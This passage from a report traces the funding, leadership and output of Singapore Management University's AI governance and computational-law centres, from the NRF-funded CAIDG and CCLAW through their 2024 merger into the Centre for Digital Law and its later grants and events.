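There is better evidence of contact with officials. Yeong, PDPC's deputy commissioner, gave the keynote at the December 2019 conference, and Josh Lee of IMDA spoke there about the Framework. There, however, the regulators were explaining their policy to the academics. The centre also wrote that it was "excited to support" the Monetary Authority's efforts on AI in finance, which is a statement of intent. According to SMU's Yong Pung How School of Law, Findlay joined the National Robotics Programme and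 a Law Society subcommittee on criminal procedure. These posts gave him access, but there is no public account of how he used it.

In June 2020 the centre's deputy director, Chik (2020), published *Changes to the Singapore Personal Data Protection Act*, a commentary on an academic website. It analysed a bill to amend the data protection law and the bill's effects on pandemic control. The commentary may have informed the debate, but it came late to change the text of the bill, which already drew on several years of consultations.

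The clearest case is a project on intellectual property and AI that the centre finished in September 2022 with support from IMDA and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore. It took up one of the topics that PDPC had left out of the Framework and referred to the centre. The researchers held focus groups with AI practitioners, in-house lawyers, lawyers from private firms, and policymakers from ministries and state agencies. According to SMU Yong Pung How School of Law, the aim was to learn how these groups saw regulation in the field, so that policymakers could better balance the needs of innovators and the public. The centre published a report that the agencies could use, but there is no record of whether they changed any rule or guideline because of the project.

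By 2022, the school's Centre for Computational Law had given IMDA a working app that helps users determine whether they must report a data breach. IMDA could also use it internally. A policy centre's output is harder to trace, since officials can take an idea from a paper or seminar without citing it.

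## After the grant: new funding and the merger into the Centre for Digital Law

Jason Grant Allen became director of CAIDG on 1 January 2023, in what should have been the last year of the five-year grant. He had joined the law school only the previous August. According to Lee, he came from a research post at the Humboldt University of Berlin and was a founding partner of an Australian technology law firm. The publications in his CV (Allen, 2025) are mostly about money, digital assets and public law, with AI appearing mainly from 2022. Findlay stayed as a research fellow until the end of 2023 and Chik remained deputy director, so the change was fairly gradual.

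By August 2023 the centre had three new research streams: data governance, emerging technology regulation and digital law. Unlike the original three, none had AI in its name. The centre explained that its first five years had shown how much AI matters to emerging technology in general, and how much depends on the setting in which people use it. The broader scope also suited Allen's research.

The largest event of his first year was the Online Harms Symposium, which the centre held with the Ministry of Law on 25–27 September 2023. The organisers wanted to find new legal remedies for victims. The subjects included harassment, intimate image abuse, deepfakes and "cancel culture", only some of which concern AI. The symposium gave the centre direct contact with legal policymakers, but it is hard to tell how much it influenced them.

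In February 2024 the centre and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore published *When Code Creates*, a report on AI and intellectual property law. The report may well have grown out of the centre's project on the same subject, which it finished in September 2022.

### When did the grant end?

Neither NRF nor SMU appears to have published an end date for the grant. A five-year term would have ended in June 2023 if counted from the award, or in September 2023 if counted from the centre's opening. SMU now describes the work under the grant in the past tense, without mentioning an extension or renewal.

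However, *Bridging computer science and law*, a page on the website of SMU's Centre for Computational Law (CCLAW), listed events from 2024 and still described CAIDG as "supported by" NRF and IMDA. This is weak evidence, because organisations often leave such descriptions unchanged for years. Funders also sometimes give researchers more time to spend leftover grant money, so some of it may have lasted into 2024.

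Most likely, the grant ran out in the second half of 2023 or somewhat later and NRF did not renew it. The centre kept its name and continued to hold events for at least another year.

### The Centre for Computational Law

The law school's other technology centre, CCLAW, had more than three times CAIDG's average annual funding. In March 2020 Singapore Management University (2020) announced that NRF had awarded the university S$15 million, or S$3 million a year, for a five-year Research Programme in Computational Law, to be based in the new centre from April. Global Legal Post's *Singapore government commits $11m to fund legal tech research programme* put the grant at US$10.8 million.

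CAIDG studied how the law should deal with technology, while CCLAW tried to change how people write the law. CCLAW's main project was L4, a programming language for laws, contracts and other rules. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Research Project in Computational Law (RPCL)* explains that accountants have spreadsheets and designers have Photoshop, but lawyers still rely on word processors, which help with little besides typing.

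A drafter who uses L4 writes a rule in a fixed grammar instead of ordinary prose. Software can then check the rule for undefined terms, ambiguities and cases the drafter forgot, much as programmers' tools check code. It can also turn the rule into a web application that asks users questions and works out how the rule applies to them. In some cases it might be possible to prove that a contract is consistent and complies with legislation.

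CCLAW tried this on a personal accident policy from a Singapore insurer it did not name. Once the team had written the policy in L4, a customer could answer questions to find out what they could claim and how much. CCLAW showed the result as a proof of concept at the Singapore FinTech Festival in November 2023.

An insurance policy is an easy test for a formal language, because much of it consists of definitions, dates and sums. Many legal terms, such as "reasonable care", require judgement. A formal language can mark where judgement is needed, but a person still has to make the decision.

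NRF also expected commercial results. Wong Meng Weng, who led the research, and Alexis Chun, CCLAW's industry director, had founded the legal technology startup Legalese. It became the programme's lead industry partner and was to commercialise the findings through a spin-out company. Wong and Chun therefore had a business interest in the research's success, which is common when universities commercialise technology.

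By the end of 2023, CCLAW had published 9 academic and 17 non-academic papers, according to SMU Yong Pung How School of Law's *Shaping the Future of Law Annual Report 2023*. That is fewer papers for the money than CAIDG produced, but CCLAW's main product was software, and engineers cost more than legal research. Work on L4 continued after the merger. Since 2024 the team has worked with the office that drafts Jersey's legislation, and a 2025 version of L4 runs inside VS Code, a popular code editor.

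### The merger of 2024

CAIDG and CCLAW merged in 2024 to form CDL. The law school has not given an exact date, but CAIDG was still organising events under its own name in March and June. On 26 and 27 November the law school held the Global Digital Economy Forum with the Australian National University, and SMU Yong Pung How School of Law's *Shaping the Future of Law Yearbook 2024-2025* credits the forum to CAIDG. According to SMU Centre for Digital Law's *ANU-SMU Global Digital Economy Forum 2024*, Allen announced the formation of CDL at the end of the first day.

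The merger became public on 26 November 2024. It probably took effect then or in the following weeks, since Allen dates his directorship of CDL from 2024. The university may have approved it earlier. By March 2025 outside partners were using the new name, as the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) did when it announced an agreement with SMU on joint events and research.

#### Why the school merged them

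The law school gave general reasons for the merger, calling it a "new chapter" in its commitment to shaping law and technology and saying the new structure would help the centre keep up with unpredictable technological, economic and political change. The SMU Centre for Digital Law's website adds the intellectual reason that "digital law" covers both the regulation of digital technology and its use in legal work. These two areas correspond closely to what CAIDG and CCLAW did.

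None of these statements mentions money, but the timing suggests it played a part. CAIDG's grant had probably run out about a year earlier, and CCLAW's five-year grant would have ended around April 2025. Without either grant, the school would have had good reason to pay for one director and one administration instead of two. But the two centres already worked closely together, and "digital law" had been the name of a CAIDG stream since 2023, so the school might have merged them even with new grants.

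#### Leadership and structure

Allen leads CDL, with Liu Han-Wei as deputy director. The school's 2025 faculty list shows no CDL post for Lim How Khang, who had directed CCLAW, though he still runs the school's degree in computing and law. In this sense CAIDG's leadership took over the merged centre, although CCLAW had more funding.

CDL has three research clusters and a technical lab, which SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Research Clusters* describes as follows:

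- Digital Economy covers online trade, platforms, data as an asset and the effects of technology on jobs.
- Digital Society is about how platforms and data change communities, institutions and people's rights.
- Digital Government deals with the use of technology in public services and official decisions.
- The Computational Law & LegalTech Lab works across all three. It uses surveys, experiments and simulations to study how technology affects the law, and also builds digital tools.

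AI governance is now one of several themes that run across the centre's clusters, alongside subjects such as digital sovereignty and climate change. Neither the centre nor any cluster is named after it any more, but many of the projects are still about AI. One tests whether language models can safely remove personal details from Singapore court decisions, so that researchers could use more of the decisions. Another looks at the environmental impact of AI, such as its energy and water use.

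### How CDL pays for its work

CDL relies on project grants, gifts and company support. It does not appear to have published a budget, and most of the amounts are unknown.

| Source | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRF grant to CAIDG, for comparison | S$4.5 million | 5 years from 2018 | Whole research programme |
| Ministry of Education | S$250,000 | 2 years from December 2023 | Responsible AI in public administration |
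| AI Singapore | S$500,000, shared with two other institutions | 3 years from March 2024 | Language models for governance in Singapore |
| Yong Pung How Fellowship | Not published | First award in 2025 | Projects that could attract outside funding |
| Discovery Research Fund | Not published | Open to donations | Early-stage research |
| Google | Not published | Three workshops, the first in June 2024 | AI and intellectual property |
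| Microsoft | Not published | Since 2020 | Dialogues on AI governance in Asia |

The two state grants date from CAIDG's last year, and Allen is a joint principal investigator on both. For the Ministry of Education, he and David Lo, an SMU professor, are studying how officials can use AI responsibly when they make decisions or provide services. The SMU Centre for Digital Law argues that managers need to supervise the system even if the software improves, and that people may need ways to challenge it in court when it goes wrong. The AI Singapore project adapts existing language models to governance problems in Singapore.

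The two grants together averaged about S$292,000 a year while both were running, roughly a third of CAIDG's annual funding from NRF. The law school's share was smaller because the researchers were spread over several institutions. CDL may have other income that it has not disclosed. At the November 2024 forum, Allen and Liu also gathered ideas for a bid to a higher tier of Ministry of Education funding, for research on Singapore's place in a "multipolar digital world order". There is no sign that the bid succeeded.

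#### Gifts

The Yong Pung How Fellowship is funded by a gift from the family of the late Yong Pung How, the former chief justice after whom the school is named. Nydia Remolina won the first CDL fellowship in 2025, for a project on financial services inside "super apps" in Asia. The fellowship is meant to help researchers attract outside money, so it is more like seed funding than a replacement for the grant. The family's gift also paid for five fellowships at the school's commercial law centre.

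The Discovery Research Fund accepts donations for work that does not yet meet the requirements of ordinary grants. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Discovery Research* lists visiting researchers, fieldwork by doctoral students and open-access publishing among the fund's uses. GovInsider, a publication about technology in government, made the first contribution in connection with Allen's appearance at its conference. The money went to a study of how cities govern "smart" infrastructure. Singapore Management University's donation page, *Centre for Digital Law Discovery Research Fund*, lists suggested gifts of S$1,000, S$3,000 and S$5,000. The NRF grant averaged S$900,000 a year, equal to 180 gifts of the largest size.

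#### Companies

CDL hopes for steadier income from an Industry Alliance of companies, which would support an annual conference and private discussions with officials and civil society as observers. The plan is older than CDL, as CAIDG referred to "our Industry Alliance" as one of its partners in August 2023. In its 2024–2025 yearbook, the law school said it was still preparing the launch and had secured several key donors. CDL had not announced a launch on its home page by 1 December 2026, so the alliance has probably not formally started.

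CCLAW had run a similar scheme. Its *Get Involved! Join our Industry Affiliate Programme* lists annual fees from $15,000 for organisations with fewer than 50 employees to $50,000 for those with more than 100. If these were Singapore dollars and the alliance charged the same, CDL would need 18 large members to replace the NRF grant.

Companies also support individual projects and events. Google backed a colloquium on AI and intellectual property in the Asia-Pacific, which met three times and led to a special issue of papers. In 2026 Alibaba and CDL held a half-day seminar on copyright. Both companies have a direct interest in the subject because copyright law affects what data they can use to train their AI models. As with Microsoft's dialogue, there appears to be no public evidence that either company influenced the work.

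The old grant gave CAIDG five years of predictable income, though under state oversight. CDL depends less on any single funder, but its researchers probably spend more time looking for money, and subjects without a wealthy sponsor may be harder to fund. A technology company would have been unlikely to fund CAIDG's pandemic papers on state surveillance, for instance.

### CDL in 2026

CDL's largest event so far was the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL), held from 8 to 12 June 2026. The conference began in 1987 and is the leading one in its field, according to its organising association, IAAIL (2025). The 2026 conference was the first held in Asia. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *21st International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL 2026)* puts attendance at more than 250.

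The keynotes were mainly about using AI in legal work. Weixing Shen of Tsinghua University argued that reliable legal AI needs structured legal knowledge. Aidan Xu, the High Court judge in charge of innovation in Singapore's courts, discussed the benefits and risks of AI for judges. Ken Satoh, who directs a research centre in Japan, showed how a language model could extract rules and facts from a text for a logic program to reason with, which makes the result easier to check.

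This is closer to CCLAW's work than to CAIDG's. CCLAW had co-hosted a workshop at the 2023 conference, and its own workshop series on computational legal studies reached its fifth edition under CDL in 2026. CAIDG's work continued at the centre on a smaller scale, with events such as a roundtable on technology governance with the Tech for Good Institute.

### How the state now funds AI governance research

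The state still pays for research on AI governance, but much of the money that SMU's lawyers can apply for now goes to projects that cross disciplines and institutions. One source is AI Singapore, whose 2023 governance call, with the caps already described, was for research on whether people should trust AI and whether they will. AI Singapore's *2023 AISG Governance Grant Call Administrative Guidelines* required projects to address an important need or problem and excluded any that were "solely curiosity-driven". This helps to explain why CDL seeks donations for exploratory work.

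AI Singapore's next call, the *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025*, required lawyers and social scientists to work with technical researchers. It offered up to S$1.2 million per project over three years, with up to S$900,000 for the technical side and up to S$300,000 for the humanities and social sciences. A law professor could therefore get at most S$100,000 a year, including overheads. The four themes were discrimination, copyright, social resilience and the control of AI agents.

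The Social Science Research Council offered a larger opportunity through a one-off scheme. Its *2025 Special Programmatic Grant* lists four winning projects, including Inclusive AI Governance in Southeast Asian Cities, a four-year programme at SMU's Urban Institute led by the geographer Orlando Woods. SMU Urban Institute's *Major Research Grant Awarded* (2026) announced the award on 4 August 2026, although Loh had already reported it in SMU's research newsletter in May. The size of the grant is not public, but Woods called it his largest yet.

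The law school takes part in the programme but does not run it. Allen is one of six co-principal investigators, each of whom will lead a theme such as policy, education or healthcare. The other five come from sociology, geography, urban design and public policy, at SMU and two other universities.

The researchers will study Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok, Jakarta, Ho Chi Minh City and Manila. They plan to survey up to 3,000 people in each city and conduct about 1,320 long interviews in total. They will also follow two or three public AI systems per city from policy and purchase to everyday use. This fieldwork is much larger in scale than CAIDG's focus groups with developers, and it could show whether official principles make any difference to residents. The results will include a handbook for policymakers.

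The Ministry of Education, which funds the scheme, wants it to help establish Singapore as a "thought leader", almost the same phrase that NRF and IMDA used in their 2018 call for CAIDG. Woods worries that findings from the first two years could be irrelevant by the fourth, so he wants to concentrate on how institutions and residents deal with AI rather than on individual systems, which will soon be out of date.
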